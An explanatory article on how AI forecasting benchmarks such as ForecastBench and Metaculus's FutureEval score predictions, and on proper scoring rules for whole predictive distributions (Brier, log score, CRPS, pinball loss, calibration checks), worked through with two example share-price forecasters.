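# Scoring AI forecasters on the whole predictive distribution

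## What does a forecast distribution contain, and what do current AI forecasting tests score?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, while an ordinary prediction names one. Meteorologists and central banks have published probabilistic forecasts for decades. More recently, researchers and companies have built forecasters from large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The system receives a question about the future, usually reads some news, and returns a probability or a range. Once the outcome is known, evaluators score the forecast against it.

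Evaluators can score a forecaster's best guess, the probability it gave to one event, or its whole predictive distribution. The choice matters because two forecasters can share a best guess and still disagree greatly about what might happen.

### Two forecasters with one best guess

Two forecasters, A and B, predict the price of a company's share six months from now. The share costs $100 today, and both expect it to cost $100 then. A single number like this is a *point forecast*. Both also assign probabilities to the possible prices using a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of $10 for A and $40 for B. A normal distribution puts about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of the middle, so A thinks the price will probably be between $90 and $110, and B thinks between $60 and $140.

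Each bell curve is a *predictive distribution*, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible value of a quantity. Statisticians often write it as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. F(120) is 0.977 for A and 0.691 for B. A *quantile* is the value of x at which F reaches a given probability. The p90 is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below, and the p10 is the same for 10%. The p50 is the median, with even odds on either side.

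| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 40 |
| p10 to p90 | 87 to 113 | 49 to 151 |
| Chance of a price above 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a price above 120 | 2.3% | 31% |
| Chance of a price above 150 | 1 in 3.5 million | 11% |
| Absolute error if the price is 130 | 30 | 30 |

If the price turns out to be $130, A and B have the same absolute error, which is the distance between the point forecast and the outcome. Both forecast $100, so both missed by $30. Their errors would also match at any other price, so squaring them or averaging over a thousand such questions would not separate the two forecasters. But A put the chance of a price of $130 or more at about 1 in 740, while B put it at 23%. An investor who has bet against the share and cannot pay if it passes $150 is practically safe if A is right, but has about a one in ten chance of ruin if B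 is right.

Spread can also be measured by the *variance*, the square of the standard deviation, which is 100 for A and 1,600 for B. Spread doesn't fully describe a distribution's shape. B's curve puts 0.6% of its probability below zero, which is impossible for a share price. A lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, stays above zero. One with a median of 100 and a spread roughly like B's has its p10 at 60, which is 40 below the median, and its p90 at 167, which is 67 above it. Statisticians call this lopsidedness *skew*. It pulls the *mean*, the probability-weighted average of all the values, up to 108 while the median stays at 100. The best single guess then depends on how errors are scored. The median minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error.

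The parts of a distribution far from its centre are its *tails*, where outcomes are rare and often costly. Curves that look alike near the centre can differ a lot in the tails. B's bell curve gives a 0.6% chance of a price above 200, while the lognormal curve gives 4%.

A single outcome rarely shows whether A or B had the right spread, since a price of 104 is plausible under both forecasts. Judging spread takes a record of many forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. For ranges, the corresponding check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. A's interval from p10 to p90 should contain 80% of outcomes. If A keeps issuing forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 and the actual prices have a standard deviation of 40, the interval will contain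 about 25%. If B's forecasts are instead much too wide, B's interval will contain nearly every outcome, which is also a failure because it should miss 20% of them.

Calibration alone is too easy a target, because a forecaster who ignored the details of every question and always submitted the historical spread of prices could be well calibrated but nearly useless. Such a forecaster's distributions would lack *sharpness*, which is how concentrated a distribution is. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) adopt the goal set by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, which is to make distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

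Xu and colleagues also treat forecasting a number and forecasting the probability of an event as two forms of one underlying problem. For quantities, the connection is exact. The probability that the share will end above 120 is 1 − F(120), so a forecaster who gives only that probability reveals one point on the curve. Giving the whole of F answers the same question for every threshold.

### ForecastBench: one probability at a time

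The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test that commentators cite most when they compare AI and human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Software gathers questions from nine sources every night and releases a new set every two weeks. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

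Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, described the updated format in autumn 2025. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them, the dataset questions, by applying templates to public data series such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of political violence. One asked whether a 30-year expected inflation rate would have increased a year later, and another asked whether the Philippines would see more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous 360 days. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or vote on questions such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, and one for each market question.

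Every answer is a probability of "yes", and the benchmark scores it with the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the result. Bastani and colleagues adjust the score for each question's difficulty, so that forecasters who answered different questions can share a leaderboard.

Many of the dataset questions ask whether a value, such as a rate, will have increased. This puts the threshold at the current value, which is the middle of the distribution for a forecaster who expects little change. For A and B, the equivalent question is whether the share will cost more than today's $100 in six months. Both answer 50%, so their Brier scores are identical whichever way the price goes, and the question can't distinguish between them any more than absolute error could. Some market questions do test the tails, though each still tests only one point on the curve. Two examples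 from the September 2025 round asked about 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the United States and about 100 uniformed casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan.

Bastani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark. Their examples of what it leaves out include the 95th percentile of a week's change in Apple's share price and a full probability density for next quarter's inflation.

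Since March 2026 the leaderboard's headline number has been the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds defined in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight earns 100%, and a forecaster who always answers 50% earns 50%. They wrote that the index, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe. A reader objected that a nonlinear transformation can break this property. On a single question the index equals one minus the absolute error, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by answering 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and published a correction. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

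### FutureEval: whole distributions, on some questions

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast world events, runs a test for forecasting programs, or bots, called FutureEval. Bots give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a list of probabilities for a multiple-choice question. For a numerical question, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, they give a full probability distribution. Metaculus knows of no other benchmark that evaluates such detailed distributions.

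FutureEval has a leaderboard and a series of tournaments. For the leaderboard, Metaculus runs the major models with one fixed prompt. In the tournaments, which last about four months each, outside developers enter their own bots for a share of $50,000. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer about a hundred of the tournament questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots.

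The scoring uses *peer scores*, which are essentially differences in log scores. A log score depends on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened or, for a numerical question, on the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual value. If the share ends at exactly $100, A's curve is four times as high there as B's, while at $130 B's curve is 17 times as high as A's. A scores higher if the share ends within about $17 of $100, and B scores higher if it ends further away.

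To compare groups, Metaculus merges several forecasters into a team, taking the median of their probabilities for yes-or-no questions and averaging their distributions for numerical ones. The choice of method affects the tails. Suppose nine forecasters think like A and one thinks like B. If they are asked whether the share will pass 150, their median probability is practically zero, and the dissenter has no effect. Averaging their distributions instead gives a chance of about 1%, because of the dissenter.

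Numerical questions were a minority even in Metaculus's comparison of bots and Pros for the spring 2026 season. Of the 99 questions, 63 were yes-or-no and 21 were numerical. The bots did slightly better than the Pros on the numerical questions, but Metaculus considers that sample too small to rely on.

### Parity, and a human baseline from 2024

Both tests compare AI forecasters with people. ForecastBench uses *superforecasters*, people who have repeatedly ranked near the top in forecasting tournaments. In autumn 2025 they led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated past progress linearly and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026. By March 2026, a similar extrapolation of the new index gave a date of May 2027.

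In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, but the best came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

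"Indistinguishable" here means only that the institute's test did not reject the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41 times in 100. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. Failing to reject equality does not establish it, and the institute cautions that the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. It also notes that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

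Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, made that caveat its main objection. According to its *Not So Fast*, published the same month, the human side of the comparison is a snapshot of individuals working largely alone and barely updating their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The snapshot is also small. Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores from the benchmark's public data in a forum analysis, *The Copier Line*, and counted 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The overall score weights the two kinds equally, so half of the human result depends on the 57 market questions.

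Good Judgment also complained that AI forecasters may be copying the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated it, with a correlation of 0.994. Good Judgment asked whether today's leaders do the same in a more elaborate way. By Dominus's numbers, a forecaster who submitted the displayed price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and one who submitted the fresher price from the day of submission would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's position. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Cassi and the superforecasters were each significantly more accurate than the market when tested individually, but not after a correction for running 527 tests.

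ForecastBench can fairly be criticized for the age of its human baseline. FutureEval avoids this problem because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and its results now agree with ForecastBench's. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the Pro team by 20 points a question. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) put the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Good Judgment's remark in July that the Pros had led every season by a large margin is therefore out of date. The best individual forecasters are still human. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

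Observers of the field have changed their views too. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalled writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions; by August he thought they were close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he is not neutral. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. After talking to people at the institute, he says the open problems are in less traditional questions, such as conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at those.

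Forecasting a whole distribution is another skill that the parity result barely covers, since ForecastBench has compared humans and machines only on yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, argues for testing it because most of the company's client work involves quantities or several possible outcomes, and the clients need a probability distribution.

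The institute's July announcement listed quantile questions for fall 2026, alongside a new round of superforecaster predictions. If a question asked for the p90, for example, A would answer 113 and B would answer 151. The announcement did not specify which quantiles forecasters would have to give or how the institute would score them. No public notice of a launch had surfaced by early December 2026, and the status of the questions is uncertain.

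## How can a whole distribution be scored against one outcome?

A forecast distribution covers every possible share price, but only one price will occur. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns the distribution and that one outcome into a number. Some authors write scores as rewards, but the formulas below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Scores that a forecaster cannot game

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that weather forecasters had no reason to game. He noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that analysing how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather. He proposed the squared-difference score that ForecastBench now uses.

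Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, which is why the Brier Index rewards answers of 0% or 100% on a single question.

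Brier tried the score on ten actual rain forecasts. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the version used today. The forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast, 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. Write S(F, y) for the penalty when the forecast is F and the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, for every distribution G that the forecaster might believe and every F that the forecaster might report,

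$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y),$$

where the expectation treats the outcome Y as a draw from G.

There are infinitely many proper rules. For yes-or-no events, each one comes from a curve H(p) that bulges upward and gives the expected penalty for an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability p. The Brier score's curve is p(1 − p). If a forecaster believes p but reports q, their expected penalty is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent never lies below the curve, so misreporting never lowers the expected penalty. The tangent's heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the penalties if the event does or doesn't happen, which for the Brier score are (1 − q)² and q². *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) extended this construction to forecasts of almost any kind.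 *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it with completing a line of theory that began in 1956.

Gneiting and Raftery also tested improper scoring rules. Their data were 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, each with five computer simulations run 48 hours ahead. The simulations agreed with one another too closely. The typical error of their average was 3.30 millibars, about 1.55 times their typical standard deviation of 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of simulations into a bell curve, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. The best r was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper rules, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper rules that can sound just as sensible. One improper rule was the height of the forecast curve at the actual value, and the other was the probability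 that the forecast gave to a neighbourhood around that value. Tuning with either one would have made an already overconfident forecast nearly certain.

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Which of two wrong forecasts scores better depends on the rule. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that two popular rules, the log score and the CRPS, can differ on whether too narrow or too wide a spread is penalized more.

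### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It comes from the tangent construction with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), so it is proper too. For a numerical outcome, the height of the forecast curve, or *density*, takes the place of the probability:

$$\text{log score}=-\log f(y).$$

Density is probability per unit, here per dollar. If the share from the first section ends at $100, A's curve is 0.040 high there and B's is 0.010, so A scores 3.2 and B scores 4.6. If it ends at $150, A's curve is 0.00000015 high and B's is 0.0046, so A scores 15.7 and B scores 5.4. The gap of 10.3 means B's curve is about 31,000 times as high at that price. Measuring the price in cents would add 4.6 to every score and leave the gaps unchanged.

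The log score depends only on the density that the forecast gave to the actual value. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result that, under some regularity conditions, every proper rule with this property is a rescaled log score plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. Such a rule gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between $140 and $149, another spreads it evenly between $0 and $9, and the share ends at $150. Both gave the outcome a density of zero, so both receive an infinite penalty, although the first forecaster was nearly right.

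Organisers sometimes cap the penalty so that it can't be infinite. The FluSight Challenge, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped it at 10. The capped score is no longer proper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

### The CRPS: a Brier score at every threshold

In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), Matheson and Winkler objected that the log score does not depend on how much probability lies near the outcome. They proposed a different way to construct a score, published in a journal as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976).

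An experimenter picks a threshold x, keeps it secret and asks for the whole distribution F. Once the outcome y is known, the experimenter scores one yes-or-no forecast, the probability F(x) that the outcome would be x or less. Any threshold might be the secret one, so the forecaster should be honest about all of them. But the score then depends on the luck of the draw, so the experimenter adds up the penalties over every threshold instead. With the Brier score as the penalty, the total is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

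$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 if it is more. If the share ends at $150, the Brier scores at thresholds $20 apart are:

| Threshold | A's probability of that price or less | A's Brier score | B's probability of that price or less | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
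| 60 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| 80 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.309 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 120 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.691 | 0.478 |
| 140 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.708 |
| 160 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.933 | 0.004 |
| 180 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.001 |

Adding up each column and multiplying by the $20 gap between thresholds gives 44.1 for A and 31.3 for B. As the gap shrinks to zero, the scores approach 44.4 and 31.5. Most of A's penalty comes from the thresholds between about $110 and $150, where A was almost sure the price would be lower.

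The proof that the Brier score is proper carries over one threshold at a time. A forecaster who believes G but reports F expects to lose an extra (F(x) − G(x))² at each threshold, which adds up to

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Matheson and Winkler also let the experimenter give some thresholds more weight than others, which matters for scoring the tails of a distribution.

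*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) plots a forecaster's average Brier score against the threshold. The area under the curve is the average CRPS, and the curve is higher at thresholds where the forecaster does worse.

### The CRPS as a corrected distance

The CRPS has a second form, which is easier to interpret. Let X and X′ be two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. Then

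$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which is larger for wider forecasts.

To see why the two forms agree, let H be the bold term in the integral, which is 0 for thresholds below the outcome and 1 from there on. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so an expected distance is the probability of separation added up over all thresholds. A threshold x separates X from y with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H = F + H − 2FH, and X from X′ with probability 2F(1 − F), half of which is F − F². Subtracting leaves F² − 2FH + H. Since H is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so this is (F − H)², the Brier score at x. Adding up over all thresholds gives the CRPS.

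For an outcome of $150, A's draws are $50.0 away on average and B's are $54.0 away. The second term subtracts $5.6 for A and $22.6 for B, which gives scores of 44.4 and 31.5.

A point forecast puts all its probability on one value, so X and X′ are always equal and the second term vanishes. What remains is the absolute error. The CRPS is also in the units of the outcome, here dollars, so evaluators can compare a point forecaster directly with a probabilistic one. The formula also suits forecasts that come as a list of samples, such as a set of weather simulations, because plain averages over the samples can stand in for the expectations. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is an exact formula, which the documentation of a software package gives in scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions*:

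$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

### One outcome says little

| | Price ends at $100 | Price ends at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of A | 2.3 | 44.4 |
| CRPS of B | 9.3 | 31.5 |
| CRPS of a point forecast of $100 | 0 | 50 |
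| Log score of A | 3.2 | 15.7 |
| Log score of B | 4.6 | 5.4 |

At $100 the point forecast is best, followed by A and then B. At $150 the order reverses.

A gets the better (lower) CRPS whenever the price ends within about $18 of $100. If B's distribution is the true one, A still scores better on 34% of questions. If A's is true, B scores better on about 7.5%. Averaging the scores over several questions gives a more reliable comparison. If B's distribution is true, A's expected CRPS is 27.3 and B's is 22.6, and B would have the better average over ten independent questions of this kind more than 95% of the time.

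A and B are easy to tell apart because A's standard deviation is a quarter of B's. Suppose instead that the true standard deviation is $40, and one forecaster gives $40 while another gives $50. Their expected scores are then 22.6 and 22.9. The first forecaster needs more than a hundred independent questions to have a 95% chance of leading. With 21, the number of numerical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros, that chance is only about 75%.

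Real questions are rarely independent. For example, one market crash affects many share prices. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual significance test for a difference between two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on one another across places or data series. They also warn that scores tend to vary more for forecasts with longer horizons, and that these scores can dominate an average. An average of proper scores is still proper, but as Gneiting and Raftery point out, it compares forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions, since some questions are harder to predict.

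### Scoring a few quantiles

Forecasters seldom write down a whole curve. More often they give a handful of quantiles, and each one has its own proper score, the *pinball loss*. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the p90), a stated value q and an outcome y,

$$\text{pinball loss}=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q)&\text{if } y\ge q,\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y)&\text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

The p90 receives a penalty of 0.9 for each dollar the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each dollar the outcome is below it. If the share ends at $150, A's p90 of $113 receives a penalty of 33.5, while B's p90 of $151 receives 0.13.

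Matheson and Winkler explain the logic with a newspaper seller. If missing a sale costs nine times as much as having a copy left over, the seller should stock enough to meet demand on 90% of days. With a smaller stock, one more copy would save more in missed sales than it adds in waste. With a larger stock, it would add more in waste than it saves. The two effects balance at the p90, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected pinball loss reports the p90.

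Adding up the pinball loss over every level from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 \text{pinball loss}_\tau\,d\tau.$$

Adding up the Brier score over all thresholds gives twice the pinball loss added up over all quantile levels, because both totals measure the same area. At a threshold x below the outcome, the Brier score is F(x)², which is the integral of 2τ over levels τ from 0 to F(x). Each level τ therefore contributes 2τ at every threshold between its quantile and the outcome. Its total contribution is 2τ times that distance, which is twice its pinball loss. Thresholds above the outcome work the same way with 1 − F(x). Matheson and Winkler described scores that add up over thresholds and scores that add up over levels as completely different families, but these two members differ only by a factor of two when all thresholds and levels count equally.

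When a forecast consists only of quantiles, evaluators replace the integral with an average over them. The software package in *exdqlm* (2026) uses 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths in the United States, asked its teams for 23. Bracher and colleagues score these with the *weighted interval score*, which is twice the average pinball loss, with the quantiles grouped into intervals. The score splits into the width of the intervals and the penalties for outcomes outside them, so evaluators can see whether a forecaster scored badly by being vague or by being wrong. They can't use the log score here because it requires a density, which quantiles alone do not determine.

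Suppose A and B give only nine quantiles, from p10 to p90 in steps of ten. For an outcome of $150, twice the average pinball loss is 46.0 for A and 34.4 for B, while the exact scores are 44.4 and 31.5. The ranking is the same, but both scores are too high because the average omits the levels below p10 and above p90.

To get a full curve from the quantiles, an evaluator has to assume something about its shape. The usual assumption is a straight line between neighboring quantiles, which spreads the probability evenly between them. This introduces little error where the quantiles are close together. *TabICLv2* (2026) gives an exact formula for the CRPS of such a curve, segment by segment. *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (2026) draws straight lines through forecast quantiles of electricity demand, and sets F to 0 below the lowest quantile and to 1 at and above the highest. Applied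 to B's nine quantiles, this method would put a 10% chance on a price of exactly $151 and no chance on anything higher.

Suppose forecasters B and C give the same nine quantiles for a price, but B puts the chance that it will pass $300 at less than one in a million and C puts it at 5%. Any score that depends only on those quantiles will be the same for both forecasters whatever the price turns out to be, even if it reaches $300. C can't report the higher chance through these quantiles because the p90 gives only the point where the top tenth of the distribution begins, not how probability is spread above it.

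Software can hide this gap from its users. *$t_0$* (2026) describes an AI model that forecasts a fixed set of quantiles for time series. If a user requests a more extreme level, the released version returns the outermost quantile. Across 97 test sets, outcomes fell below the returned value 89.3% of the time, whichever upper-tail level the user had requested. Extending the curve with exponential tails through the two outermost quantiles on each side brought coverage much closer to the requested levels, reaching 98.4% at the top. The model gave no new information, so the improvement came from an assumption about tails that happened to suit the data.

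### Where outcomes fall in the distribution

A score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so a bad score doesn't show which of them is poor. The simplest way to check the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts is to group them by stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts, and it rained after only about half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more.

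The equivalent check for distributions uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), F(y), which is the outcome's position in the forecast distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share ends at $104, the PIT is 0.66 for A and 0.54 for B. If a forecaster's distributions are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the p10, 20% fall below the p20 and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A ten-bar histogram of many PIT values should then be about flat, with about 10% in each bar.

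If A keeps forecasting a standard deviation of $10 and the true one is $40, the lowest and highest bars hold about 37% of outcomes each, and the histogram has a U shape. If B keeps forecasting $40 and the true one is $10, the two middle bars hold 69% between them and the histogram has a hump. A histogram that slopes to one side usually means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. Statisticians usually credit the method to a 1952 paper by Rosenblatt, though Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery trace it to Pearson in 1933.

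They also show that a flat histogram is not enough. They simulate 10,000 rounds, drawing a new number μ in each, and the outcome is μ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They compare four forecasters. The ideal one knows μ and the size of the noise. The climatological one ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused one mixes the right curve with a copy that lies one unit too high or too low. The last, named after the meteorologist Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student aims too high, one aims too low and one is too unsure.

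| Forecaster | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four histograms are essentially flat, and coverage is close to 90% for all four forecasters. Hamill's forecaster passes because the students' errors cancel out over many rounds, although each individual forecast is wrong. The climatological forecaster is calibrated but nearly useless, like the one in the first section. The average CRPS and the average log score both separate the four and rank the ideal forecaster first.

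## Do different scoring rules favour different errors in variance and skew?

CRPS and the log score are both proper, but they can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Suppose the true standard deviation of the share price is $20, so A's $10 is half the true value and B's $40 is twice it. CRPS then ranks A ahead of B, and the log score does the reverse.

It might seem simpler to ask each forecaster for the variance and score that number directly, but no scoring rule can do this.

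### Variance can't be scored without the mean

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) mainly shows that some features of the far tail cannot be scored at all. It begins with an older condition that any scorable property must meet. If two distributions share the value t, a mixture of them must have the value t too. To see why, suppose a score makes the property's true value the best report, and a coin toss decides which of the two distributions produces the outcome. The expected score of any report is then the average of its expected scores under the two distributions. Since t is the best report under both, it is also the best under the mixture, so the mixture must have the value t.

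The mean passes this test, because any mixture of two distributions with a mean of 100 also has a mean of 100. Variance fails it. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, as does an outcome that is certain to be 1, but a fair coin toss between them has variance ¼. A score that made a variance of 0 the best report in both certain cases would also make it the best report for the coin toss. Skew has the same problem if we measure it by the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is 0 in both certain cases but 0.072 if the outcome is 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise.

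The variance can be scored if the forecaster reports two numbers, the mean of Y and the mean of Y². Squared error is a proper score for each, and the variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) defines a property's complexity as how many numbers a forecaster must report before the property can be scored, which is two for the variance. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) points out that one report is enough if the evaluator sees two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between the outcomes equals the variance on average, so the evaluator can score the reported variance by its squared error against that value. This suits repeatable experiments but not share prices, because a share has only one price on a given date.

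The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* puts the mean μ and the standard deviation σ into one formula:

$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=2\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes a large stated spread, and the second penalizes misses that are large compared with that spread. Apart from constants, the score is the log score of a normal distribution with the forecast's mean and variance, whatever the forecast's actual shape.

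It therefore cannot detect skew. The lognormal forecast from the first section has a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 45. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets exactly the same Dawid–Sebastiani score at every possible price. Yet the lognormal forecast gives a 1.1% chance of a price above $250, against 0.08% for the bell curve. The score is proper but not strictly proper, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, explain. They also describe an *error-spread score* that takes skew into account:

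$$\mathrm{ESS}(F,y)=\bigl(\sigma^2-(\mu-y)^2-(\mu-y)\,\sigma\gamma\bigr)^2,$$

where γ is the forecast's skewness. It compares the squared miss with the variance, and allows for a larger miss on the side with the longer tail. If the price ends at $250, the lognormal forecast gets less than a third of the bell curve's penalty.

Even a strictly proper score has trouble testing a forecast's variance. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, note that mixing a tiny probability of an extreme distribution into a forecast can give it any variance while hardly changing its expected score. Suppose B adds a one-in-a-million chance of a price of $1,000,000. B's standard deviation rises from $40 to about $1,000, but its expected CRPS changes by about a ten-thousandth of a cent. No realistic number of outcomes could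 show whether the change was an improvement. In practice, a score tests the spread of the outcomes that actually occur, which can be very different from the variance.

### Too wide or too narrow

A forecast's *excess score* is its expected score minus the score that the true distribution would get. For bell curves it has a simple formula. If the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of s, then

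$$\text{excess CRPS}=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}-1-s}{\sqrt{\pi}},\qquad \text{excess log score}=\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}-\frac12 .$$

| Forecast standard deviation (true value 1) | Excess CRPS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.117 | 6.114 |
| ½ | 0.046 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.918 |

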